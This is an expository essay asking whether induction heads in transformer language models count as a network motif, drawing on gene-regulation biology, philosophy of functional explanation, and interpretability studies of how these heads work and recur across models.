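# Induction heads as a network motif: does the need to copy from context explain them?

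## What a motif is and what would make induction heads one

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word or word fragment and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Induction heads appear in many separately trained transformers, often abruptly and early in training, which raises the question of whether they form because a language model needs to copy from its context.

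Since the early 2000s, biologists have argued about whether network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in the networks that control genes, are common because they are useful. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks compute, borrowed the word "motif" from biology, and the same difficulties apply to their use of it.

### The feed-forward loop

A cell controls its genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA near a gene and raise or lower the rate at which the cell makes that gene's product. Some of those products are also transcription factors, so genes regulate other genes. This regulation can be drawn as a network with a node for each gene and an arrow from each regulator to its target. In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) searched networks of this kind, and several other kinds, for small patterns of arrows. Biologists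 call a pattern a motif if it occurs significantly more often in the real network than in randomly shuffled versions where every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing arrows.

There are thirteen ways to connect three nodes with arrows. In the gene networks of the bacterium *E. coli* and of baker's yeast, only one of these, the feed-forward loop, qualified as a motif. The *E. coli* network contained 40 feed-forward loops, compared with an average of 7 in its shuffled versions, and the yeast network contained 70, compared with an average of 11.

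In a feed-forward loop, gene X regulates gene Y, and X and Y together regulate gene Z. Mangan and Alon, in *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, point out that each of these three interactions can be activation or repression, which gives eight types. Suppose all three are activation, and Z switches on only when X and Y are both active (an AND rule). When a signal activates X, the cell starts to make Y, and Z stays off until enough Y has built up. If the signal stops before then, Z never switches on. If the signal lasts, Z switches on after a delay. When the signal ends, Z switches off without a delay, because X becomes inactive and the AND rule is no longer met.

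The length of the delay follows from simple assumptions. Let the cell make Y at a constant rate β and lose it at a rate α per molecule. Starting from nothing, the amount of Y climbs as

Y(t) = (β/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

towards a ceiling of β/α. If Z requires an amount K of Y, the delay is

T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − Kα/β)].

When K is half the ceiling, T is (ln 2)/α, which is one half-life of the protein Y. The circuit responds only to pulses longer than T, so it acts as a filter for persistence.

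Living cells behave this way in at least one case. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, studied the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose, which are wired in a feed-forward loop. They abruptly switched the input, a small signalling molecule called cAMP, on or off and tracked the response with fluorescent proteins. The response lagged when the input came on and was quick when it went off.

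This behaviour could explain why the pattern is so common. Cells receive noisy signals, and making proteins in response to a false alarm is wasteful, so evolution would tend to keep a circuit that screens out false alarms. Milo and colleagues proposed filtering as one possible function of the loop, and the networks where they found it fit the idea fairly well. The loop was over-represented in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* (125 loops, against an average of 90 expected by chance), where many of the input cells are sensory neurons, and in electronic chips that carry out forward logic. Food webs, which move energy and do not process information, had fewer feed-forward loops than expected by chance. Even so, the field still describes the benefit to the cell as a conjecture. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, from 2026, presents the delay as typical behaviour of the circuit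 and its value for filtering noise as a hypothesis.

### Three things "because it is useful" can mean

To say that feed-forward loops exist because they filter out brief signals is to give a functional explanation, which accounts for a part by what it does for the system. Philosophers have understood such explanations in different ways, and evidence that supports an explanation understood in one way may not support it understood in another.

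Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to circulate blood. This is the contribution reading of function. The arabinose experiment largely establishes such a function for one feed-forward loop, since it shows what the circuit does in a working cell. But a part's contribution to how the system works now doesn't explain how the part came to be there, because a part that arrived by accident can contribute as much as any other.

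Larry Wright had proposed a more demanding account in 1973. For Wright, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but it is not why animals have hearts, so it is not their function. In biology, the "because" usually refers to natural selection. This selection reading is a claim about history, that ancestors with the part left more descendants because it had that effect.

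According to the design reading, a need and the constraints on meeting it make a certain design necessary, or at least likely, for any system in that situation. For example, few circuits can ignore short pulses, stop promptly, and build their delay out of slowly accumulating proteins. Such explanations are attractive because they predict that the design should recur wherever the need and constraints do. They are weakest in claiming that a particular design is likely, because a need implies only that something meets it. If three circuits would do the job equally well, the need alone cannot explain why a network has this one.

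Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for analysing an information-processing machine. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is appropriate, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A need to copy from context belongs to the computational level. An induction head is one algorithm for doing this, so supporting the design reading requires showing why networks settle on that algorithm in particular.

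The selection reading has an obvious problem when applied to a neural network, because nothing breeds or dies during training. Training starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. The network makes predictions on a batch of data, and a formula called the loss scores how bad they are. A procedure called gradient descent then works out which direction to shift each weight to lower the loss, and shifts it slightly. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, neural networks "aren't built; they're grown": after many repetitions the network predicts well, but no engineer has specified how.

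Gradient descent can still stand in for selection under Wright's definition, which requires that an effect helps explain the presence of its cause but does not require offspring. Training meets this requirement whenever a group of weights grows because its growth lowers the loss. But gradient descent follows the slope at the network's current position, so a part that is useful only when complete may form late or never. A part may also appear for reasons that have little to do with its eventual use, because the architecture makes it easy to form or because it came along with another change that lowered the loss. Claiming that training selected a part for an effect therefore requires evidence about the training run itself.

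Such evidence is much easier to get in neural networks than in biology, where nobody can rerun the evolution of yeast without noise. A researcher can train the same network twenty times from different random starts, save copies throughout training, remove a part, or change the data so that the supposed need disappears.

### Wiring that does not fix function, and motifs that come free

Two criticisms of motifs in biology bear directly on induction heads. One is that you may learn little about what a motif does from its wiring. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, examined the bi-fan, a pattern of four genes in which two regulators each control the same two targets. They modelled five variants, based on bi-fans in yeast, with about thirty differential equations, and fed them steady inputs, simultaneous hour-long pulses and staggered pulses. One variant passed its two inputs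 straight through to its two outputs, another responded only when both inputs were present, and a third responded when either was. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour, and that learning much about function from a wiring diagram also requires measurements of reaction rates or responses over time.

A far larger survey had a similar result. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* covers nearly 17 million three-gene circuits in a simplified model where each gene is either on or off. A circuit's function here is the set of gene-activity patterns it settles into from each starting state. Every one of the 104 possible wiring patterns could perform at least 12 different functions, and 93 of them could perform more than a hundred.

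Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied that this definition of function is too fine-grained. A circuit of on-off genes always ends up in a fixed state or a repeating cycle. They considered general features of that behaviour, namely how complex the division of starting states among the possible endings is and how varied the cycle lengths are. The wiring does affect those features. Their reply is fair, but it concerns only the general character of a circuit's behaviour. A motif is usually claimed to do a specific job, and the criticism still applies to that claim. For transformers, this means that knowing only which attention head feeds which would not be enough to identify an induction head, and one has to look at what the weights make the heads do.

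The other criticism is that a pattern can be common without anything having favoured it. *Evolving complexity* (Solé and Valverde, 2019) describes a model in which a network grows by copying its own parts. Each step duplicates a randomly chosen node with all its links, deletes each of the copy's links with some probability, and adds a few new ones at random. Duplication represents the accidental copying of genes, while deleting and adding links represents mutation. No step depends on whether the network does anything useful, yet with suitable settings the model reproduces the frequencies of three- and four-node patterns in human and yeast protein networks. Similar rules, in which programmers copy and edit existing files, reproduce large-scale features of the dependencies between files in big software projects.

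Solé and Valverde call such patterns spandrels, a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin brought into evolutionary biology in 1979. In architecture, a spandrel is the space left over between two arches. It has a definite shape, and builders may decorate it, but it is a by-product of setting two arches side by side. Solé and Valverde therefore argue that an unusual abundance of motifs does not by itself prove selection.

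Motif counts can also be misleading. *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* reports that common patterns are about as frequent in matching random networks as in natural ones, so the excess can shrink or vanish depending on the comparison chosen. Motifs also overlap, so a very large count may reflect a modest number of independent events. *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* finds that 68 per cent of the bi-fans in the yeast network, some 125,000 of them, sit inside just 442 larger arrays, each built on a pair of regulators with many shared targets. Two regulators with 20 targets in common make 190 bi-fans, one for every pair of targets.

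Solé and Valverde's model applies less to the feed-forward loop than it might seem, because its protein networks have undirected links, and without directions a feed-forward loop can't be told apart from any other triangle. Milo and colleagues also found the loop in unrelated sets of genes with diverse biological roles, which suggests that it arose many times and did not spread only by copying. Simulations of evolution give more direct evidence for selection. When selection in a simulated gene network rewards ignoring brief signals, feed-forward loops with the AND rule evolve readily. They evolve much less often when the simulation removes selection, leaves out the brief signals, or makes it harmless to respond to them. Genes duplicate and mutate in those control runs too, so mutation alone does not explain the difference.

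The same simulations complicate the design reading, however, because a second circuit also evolved as a filter. In this four-gene "diamond", the signal activates two regulators, one quick and one slow, and the target needs both. When the only noise to filter came from inside the cell, the diamond evolved and the feed-forward loop did not. Xiong, Gerstein and Masel (2021), in *Differences in evolutionary accessibility determine which equally effective regulatory motif evolves*, report a related result for circuits that generate pulses, where evolution produces whichever of two equally effective designs it can reach more easily. Usefulness can explain why a network contains some filter, while ease of construction explains which filter it contains. The two explanations are compatible, and an account of induction heads may well need both.

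### From gene networks to neural networks

The idea of a motif entered the study of neural networks through research on vision models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in image-recognition networks, chiefly InceptionV1. Their paper, *Zoom In*, makes three deliberately speculative claims. The first is that networks consist of features, meaning directions in a layer's activity that respond to something one can describe, such as a curve at a certain angle. The second is that weights connect features into circuits that carry out readable algorithms. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

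"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" took the term "circuit motif" from systems biology, in the hope that understanding one motif would help researchers understand every network that contains it. Its motifs are abstract patterns that the researchers noticed repeatedly. In "unioning over cases", for instance, a network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then merges the two into a detector for either. The researchers didn't compare the patterns against shuffled networks, so their standard is looser than the biologists'. That may be reasonable, since a densely connected neural network has a link of some strength between nearly every pair of neighbouring units, and the mere presence or absence of a link therefore means little.

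They called their evidence for universality anecdotal, although detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, appeared in all four of the architectures they displayed. Better evidence, they said, would require characterising a feature carefully, showing that the same feature and not merely a correlated one forms in many models, and then showing that the same structure of weights connects it to its neighbours in each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, extended the search for motifs to language models, where they found and named induction heads.

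Together, the biology, the philosophy and the work on vision suggest four conditions that a part of a trained network should meet to count as a motif, though none of these sources gives the list in this form.

1. Wiring: there is a definite pattern of connections, specific enough that an investigator could look for it in a network and fail to find it.
2. Recurrence: the pattern forms in networks trained separately from different random starts, and preferably with different architectures and data. Many copies inside one network count for little, as the yeast bi-fans show.
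3. Computation: the pattern carries out an identifiable computation, and experiments on the network confirm it. The wiring diagram cannot establish this by itself.
4. Usefulness: there is evidence that the value of the computation accounts for the pattern's presence. It would help, for example, if the pattern failed to form when the training data gave no reward for the computation.

A spandrel, meaning a structure that arises as a by-product of something else, can meet the criteria of wiring, recurrence and even computation. Only the usefulness criterion distinguishes it from a part that exists because of what it does, and usefulness is the hardest of the four to show.

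### Transformers, as far as induction heads require

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. A name like "Ralph" may be a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. At each position, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

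The training loss at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and one that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over a large amount of text. The loss has no term for copying, so if networks learn to copy, they do so because copying helps them predict the next token.

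For each position, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer in turn reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes stays available to every later layer unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

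The layers are either multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately, or attention layers, which move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Where a head reads and what it writes are determined largely independently of each other.

To choose where to read, the head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head pays to that key's position, and the amounts of attention always add up to one. To decide what to write, the head applies a fixed transformation to the vectors at the positions it attends to. If x_j is the residual stream at position j and A_ij is the attention that position i pays to position j, the head adds

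Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

to the stream at position i. The matrix W_V extracts information from the source and W_O puts it into the form in which the head writes it. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, enter only through A_ij. A head that copies, for instance, needs a product W_O W_V that turns "this token stood there" into "this token is likely next", and it needs queries and keys that point it to the right place.

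Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output. A head in a later layer can use the output of earlier heads, which has already been added to the residual stream it reads. An induction head relies on information prepared by a head in an earlier layer, so in the small attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, induction heads formed only when there were at least two layers.

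In-context learning means, broadly, that a model predicts better because of material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers use the term in two senses. In the first, it means that the model's average loss is lower late in a text than near its beginning, because by then the model has more context to use. For example, a character's surname is hard to guess on the first page and easy on the tenth. In the second, it means that the model can do a task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. A researcher might give it three English words, each followed by its French translation, then a fourth English word, and check whether it produces the French.

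Copying clearly helps with the surname, but it is much less clear how it could supply a French word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Evidence that induction heads lower the loss at later positions is therefore not yet evidence that they explain learning from examples, and the two effects need separate experiments.

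## How an induction head works

Suppose a language model receives the surname "Dursley" as three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley". To predict "ley" from context when the name appears again, the model has to find the earlier "urs" and raise the probability of the token right after it.

Moving right from "urs" to "ley" is the hard part. In the first layer, the score a head gives to "ley" depends only on "ley" and the current token, not on the "urs" before it. The induction circuit gets around this with two heads in different layers.

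### The two heads

After the sequence A B C D A, the model should predict B. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds a copy of that earlier token to the residual stream. Position 2 now encodes both its own token, B, and the token before it, A. The copy occupies different directions in the residual stream from the token's own representation, so later layers can distinguish a position that holds A from one that follows A.

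In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, A, and compares it with each position's record of the preceding token. Only position 2 has a record of A, so the head attends mostly to that position. It then copies the token there, B, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

The record of A determines where the head attends, and the B beside it determines what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues observed that when there is no match, the head attends to a special marker at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

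### Where to look and what to write

The query-key part of a head sets the attention. Position i gives position j the score

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j,

and a function called the softmax turns the scores into amounts of attention:

A_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik),

where k runs over position i and all earlier positions.

To see how the previous-token head enters this formula, let e(t) be the embedding of token t, the vector with which the residual stream begins at that token's position. Let P be the previous-token head's own product W_O W_V. If that head attends only to the preceding position, the stream at position j afterwards contains

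x_j = e(t_j) + P e(t_(j−1)) + whatever the other heads have written.

The score s_ij then includes the term

e(t_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P e(t_(j−1)),

which links the current token to the token *before* position j. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the later head's keys read what the earlier head wrote. In Q-composition the queries read it, and in V-composition the values do, which changes what the head moves and not where it attends.

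For K-composition to produce induction, the matrices in the middle of that term must give a high score when the two tokens are the same. With K-composition alone, they could pair A with any token.

The output-value part determines what happens next. At the end of the network, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the residual stream into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Attending fully to a position that holds token t changes the logits by

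W_U W_O W_V e(t).

A copying head is one for which this change mainly raises the logit of t itself.

Suppose that in the sequence A B C D A, a match scores 6 and every other position scores 0. The attention at position 5 is then as follows.

| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 0.990 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.0025 |
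| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.0025 |

The 0.990 is e⁶/(e⁶ + 4), or 403/407. If full attention to a token adds 4 to its logit, the head adds 0.99 × 4, about 3.96, to the logit of B and almost nothing to the others. If the vocabulary consists of A, B, C and D, all equally likely beforehand, the probability of B rises from 0.25 to e^3.96/(e^3.96 + 3), about 0.95. If B comes next, the loss at that position falls from 1.39 to 0.06.

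The same match score would be too weak in a long text. With one match among 1,000 positions, a score of 6 gives the match only 29 per cent of the attention, and returning to 99 per cent requires a score of about 11.5. If A has occurred twice before, followed once by B and once by C, both positions match and the head divides its attention between them.

### Reading the circuit from the weights

Elhage and colleagues inferred this mechanism partly from the model's weights. In a two-layer model without MLPs, every step from token to attention score is a matrix multiplication apart from some rescaling, so they could multiply the matrices together and inspect the result. For the matching step, the product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives how much one current token adds to the attention score of positions that come after another token. A head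 that matches identical tokens should have large positive numbers on the diagonal. The copying step gives a second table of the same size, where large positive numbers on the diagonal mean that each token raises its own logit.

With 50,000 tokens, such a table has 2.5 billion entries, so they summarised each table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue here means some combination of tokens raises its own score. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the table's diagonal, and a random matrix has about as many positive ones as negative. In the model they studied, all the induction heads had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues in both tables.

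These heads were originally chosen for their strong K-composition, but the sign of the eigenvalues is still evidence because strong composition could also have come with negative eigenvalues. The sign only describes an average, though, and a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens that it is supposed to copy.

On this reading, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a head that copies whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token works like a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a new case from the most similar past cases. A longer text supplies more past cases, so such a head should lower the loss more at later positions, which is in-context learning in the first of its two senses. If the analysis of the weights is right, this conclusion follows without running the model. They also see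 no plausible alternative explanation for two-layer attention-only models, since the only other candidates are simple copying heads, and one-layer models have those too but show much less in-context learning.

The argument shows that induction heads help with in-context learning but doesn't measure how much. Olsson and colleagues themselves rate it as weak evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning, even in small models.

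Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, reported a test alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper of how complete the two-head account is in a two-layer model, the kind where it works best. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and compared the result with removing the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65 per cent, and allowing for matches two tokens long recovered another 10.

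A stricter test from the same lab, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, gave a lower figure. It used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, and looked only at positions where the current token was of a kind for which induction is useful. The researchers ran the model on one text, but replaced the values in every part of the computation that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should not get worse. Feeding the induction heads entirely from the unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table gives the percentage of that gap closed under each hypothesis, for the queries, keys and values separately and then together.

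| What the induction heads are allowed to use | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook circuit only | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with their average attention to nearby tokens | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also the token two places back, for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also the real attention of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |

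The measure behind the 35 per cent can go below zero or above 100, so the figure is not the share of the mechanism that researchers understand. It does show that the textbook circuit is a minimal version of what the heads do, but most of the repairs extend the same computation. The heads match on more than one token, and they read a representation of the current token that other first-layer heads have altered. A further hypothesis, which treats heads that attend to copies of the current token as if they attended only to the current one, closed 86 per cent of the gap while remaining fairly specific.

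After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads in their model also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction did not change the importance of K-composition with the previous-token head.

### Two scores for finding induction heads

This kind of reading from weights fails when a model has MLP layers, because one cannot multiply matrices through their nonlinear function. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

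Write down n random tokens and then the same n tokens again. For position i in the second copy, the token that followed the earlier occurrence stands at position i − n + 1. The prefix-matching score is the average attention paid to that position:

prefix-matching score = (1/n) Σ A_(i, i−n+1), with i running from n + 1 to 2n.

A perfect induction head scores 1. With n = 25, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores just under 0.03, and a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token, one place to the left of the correct token, scores 0. In the published procedure, a block of 25 tokens appears four times in a row after a start marker, and attention to the correct token in any earlier copy counts. Olsson and colleagues leave out the most and least common tokens and average over ten such sequences.

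For the copying score they take a head's output on 25 random tokens and convert it into changes in the logits. They subtract the average change and set negative values to zero, so that only increases remain. They then compare the increase for the attended token with the increases for all tokens in the sample. Their ratio r runs from 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended one, and they rescale it to run from −1 to 1:

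copying score = 4r − 1.

In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, a head that literally repeats earlier text scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying.

A head needs both properties, because one that attends to the right place may still write something useless. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, and the tracing worked better when the probe covered the head's output as well as prefix matching.

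The random tokens rule out other explanations. A model that has learned that "Obama" often follows "Barack" can complete the name without using the context. A simple copying head can also attend to any earlier token that would plausibly come next, whether or not it followed the current token before. On ordinary text, either could be mistaken for induction. In a random sequence, no token is a more plausible successor than another, and if the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected loss on the first copy cannot be lower than 10.8. On the second copy, the loss can fall almost to zero, but only if the model uses the repetition.

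The test cannot show how the attention got to the right place, because any arrangement of earlier heads that sends it to position i − n + 1 gets the same score. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could compare the scores with measures taken from the weights, and the two agreed well, but they had no such check for larger models. Alexandre Variengien (2023), in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, complains that people often cite the mechanism found in toy models and the behaviour measured in large ones as if they were one discovery.

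Variengien adds that a random sequence contains none of the cues that a head might use in real text, so a head with a more complicated job may fall back on induction. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by calculating a similar attention score on ordinary text. This score is more representative, but it still measures attention and not the mechanism that produced it.

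### A second wiring under the same name

The same induction behaviour can come from different wiring. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Olsson and colleagues report evidence of induction heads that work without a record of the preceding token. In the sequence A B C D A, an earlier head attends from the last A to the first A and copies the first A's position, 1, to position 5. The induction head's query uses this information and shifts it forward by one, so it favours position 2, which holds B. This is called Q-composition because the query depends on the earlier head.

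A model can easily shift a position by one if it represents positions with sines and cosines. Suppose part of the vector for position p is (cos ωp, sin ωp), for some fixed frequency ω. A weight matrix can rotate this part by the angle ω, which gives (cos ω(p + 1), sin ω(p + 1)), the same part of the vector for the next position.

The design works only if the residual stream contains position information that a head can copy. GPT-2 provides this by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained apply position only when forming queries and keys, and the widely used rotary method also keeps it out of the residual stream. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a tutorial on the circuit, notes that position-shifting heads seem to form less easily than those based on K-composition, though much of this depends on the architecture. A model might also reconstruct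 positions and use those, but the tutorial's author knew of no case. Olsson and colleagues describe the GPT-2 design only briefly and without measurements, so how common it is remains unknown.

The two designs perform the same copying task and can get the same scores, but removing attention heads would affect them differently. Removing the previous-token heads should disable the first design and leave the position-shifting one largely intact. Removing the heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token should have the opposite effect.

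*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes a circuit that combines Q-composition and K-composition in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text and can use the text on both sides. A blank has no current token from which to form a query, so an early head copies the neighbouring token into the blank, and the induction head's query reads that copy (Q-composition). The same early head also records neighbours at the possible source positions, where the induction head's keys read them (K-composition). The copying is imperfect. The head whose output the paper analyses boosts the copied token more than any other in the vocabulary for only about one source token in five.

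The behavioural definition of "induction head" covers at least two circuits in ordinary language models. The wiring condition is therefore harder to meet than it first appears, because a claim that the *circuit* recurs needs evidence about which one is present.

### What remains unread in large models

Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer the induction heads in their models that had MLPs. Later work made progress by describing the residual stream in terms of features. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it can be split into a sum of terms, each pairing a feature at the current position with one at the position attended to. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this decomposition to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally, then breaks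 off in the next sentence after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally".

Part of what Kamath and colleagues found looks like the textbook circuit. Early on, a small group of heads moves information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates a feature meaning that the last token was "Aunt". But those heads attend to "Aunt" mostly because it is a title and "Sally" is a first name, not simply because it is the previous token. The heads that later bring "Sally" to the end of the prompt respond to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

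To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate. Consistent with this, fewer than half as many heads were enough when they held the attention of the others fixed. In a variant with an Aunt Mary Sue, the standard match did appear, with "Mary" at the current position matching "token after 'Mary'" at the earlier one. The match on names of aunts and uncles contributed separately to the same attention score.

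A previous-token head can be more complicated than its name suggests. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which splits weight matrices into smaller components, examined one such head as it attended from "went" back to "John". Several components, including some specific to names, produced this attention, and removing them suppressed it.

These results explain why particular heads attended where they did on particular prompts, but they do not give a rule, read from the weights, that predicts what an induction head in a large model will do on any text. Kamath and colleagues also leave open what role position plays, for example in choosing the most recent of several matches. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes the two-head circuit as sufficient in the small two-layer model but the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

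Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?* that some researchers reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that trace the whole causal path from a model's input to its output. By that standard, an induction head is only one component of the path. A full explanation would also have to show how the model identifies ABABA as a repeating two-token pattern, and how attending to an earlier B leads it to predict B.

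Most of that explanation exists for small attention-only models. The match between the current token and the record of a preceding one already identifies the pattern, so no separate step is needed, and the head's output reaches the logits directly through the unembedding. But this answer relies on the previous-token head as much as on the induction head, so the objection is right that the induction head is not a mechanism on its own. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's own short description of induction, some heads search for an earlier A while others attend to the token after it. That fits the position-shifting design better than the standard one, which suggests that sharing a name makes the two designs easy to confuse.

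The objection is stronger for large models, where dozens of layers may process a head's output before it affects a prediction. Variengien gives an example from GPT-2, in a circuit that predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. The induction heads in this circuit pass their output to another set of heads, which guide the heads that supply the name.

A motif does not have to be a complete path from input to output, however. Biologists can identify a feed-forward loop without tracing everything its target gene does, but they do need all three genes and the arrows between them. The equivalent in a transformer is the induction circuit, which includes both heads and the connection from one to the other.

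## How widely induction heads recur, and what exactly recurs

Induction heads count as a motif only if they form repeatedly in separately trained networks. Nearly every survey identifies them by scoring attention on repeated text, usually random tokens, and a high score does not establish that a model has the two-head circuit.

### Language models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half of them without MLPs. The others included small models trained only on books, a few one- and two-layer models with modified attention, and six larger models, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. Every standard model with two or more layers formed induction heads, and no standard one-layer model did.

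The evidence from these 34 models is only partly independent. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and models that shared a dataset were trained on the same examples in the same order. If some stretch of that data happened to favour induction heads, it would have affected all those models at the same point in training. This probably doesn't explain why the heads form at all, because they also formed in the models trained only on books. But one laboratory built all 34 models, and none of them could have used the position-shifting design reported in GPT-2.

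The depth of the induction heads varied. They formed in the last layer of the small attention-only models, more often in the second-to-last layer of the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, and mostly in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models.

Two outside researchers published replications alongside the paper. Scherlis reported that Redwood's two-layer attention-only models reliably formed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often just one of each. Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural test to GPT-2 and EleutherAI's open GPT-Neo models, and found likely induction heads mostly in the middle and later layers.

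More recently, Saldaña Ulloa (*Reading Without a Reader*, 2026) scored eight small open models from OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia families. Their top prefix-matching scores ranged from 0.869 to 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011.

Saldaña Ulloa then removed the top head from each model and compared the damage to in-context copying with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. The damage from removing the top head stood out in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, although with only 24 comparisons the p-value could not fall below 0.04. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or indistinguishable from chance. Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage as removing the head, or more.

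The GPT-2 result indicates that a head can score near the maximum yet matter little on its own. Those models may still rely on induction heads to copy, since a model with several can keep copying after losing one. GPT-2's alternative wiring doesn't explain the result, because the induction head does the final copying in both designs. High scores show that the attention pattern recurs, but finding out what each head contributes requires a separate experiment.

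The pattern also appears in newer model families. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) finds that Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B, like Pythia-2.8B, have heads that, when text repeats, attend to the earlier copy of the token that comes next.

Changes to the architecture alter the number and placement of induction heads. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) examined a 114-million-parameter model with multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design from DeepSeek that compresses the keys and values of all heads into one small shared vector. Five of the model's 192 heads qualified as induction heads, all in layer 12 of 24. The researchers suggest that the shared vector causes this clustering.

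That explanation is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one model, fine-tuned on simple stories, with no otherwise identical standard-attention model for comparison. Induction heads also gather in a single layer in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, which have no such bottleneck. The five heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25, but they were tested on ordinary story passages, so these scores can't be compared with scores on repeated random tokens.

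The closest case to a model without induction heads comes from *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which gives models a built-in component for copying tokens from the context. In models of 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of the network formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, counting heads that scored above 0.3 on a repeated sequence. The modified models still copied better than the ordinary ones.

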